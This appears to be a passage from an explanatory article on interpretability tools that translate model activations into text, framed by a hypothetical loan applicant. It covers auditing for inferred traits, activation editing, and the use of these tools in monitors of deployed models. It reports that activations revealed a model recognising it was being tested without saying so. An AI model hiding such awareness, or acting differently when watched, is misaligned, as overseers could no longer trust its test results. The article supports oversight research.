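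These descriptions have revealed things that a model's answer left out, such as a user's gender or occupation, inferred from context. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they also helped its researchers find cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, though its written output did not mention this. An auditor at Ana's lender might use such a tool to find out whether the model inferred her ethnicity from her address.

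Even if it did, the auditor would not know whether her ethnicity affected the decision, because a model can represent a fact without using it. To test this, the auditor could edit the activations, as Karvonen and Marks did, and see whether the decision changed. The descriptions can also be unfaithful, because a language model writes them and its training does not directly reward faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods.

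Anthropic's team used to aim for a complete account of how a model works, by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neel Nanda, who leads that team, said in a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that comparing a model's activations on pairs of prompts had been more useful than trying to understand nearly everything.

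Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A lender that uses a commercial model usually cannot read its activations, so it would have to trust the developer's account of why the model refused Ana. But the lender could test for itself whether her name or postcode made a difference.
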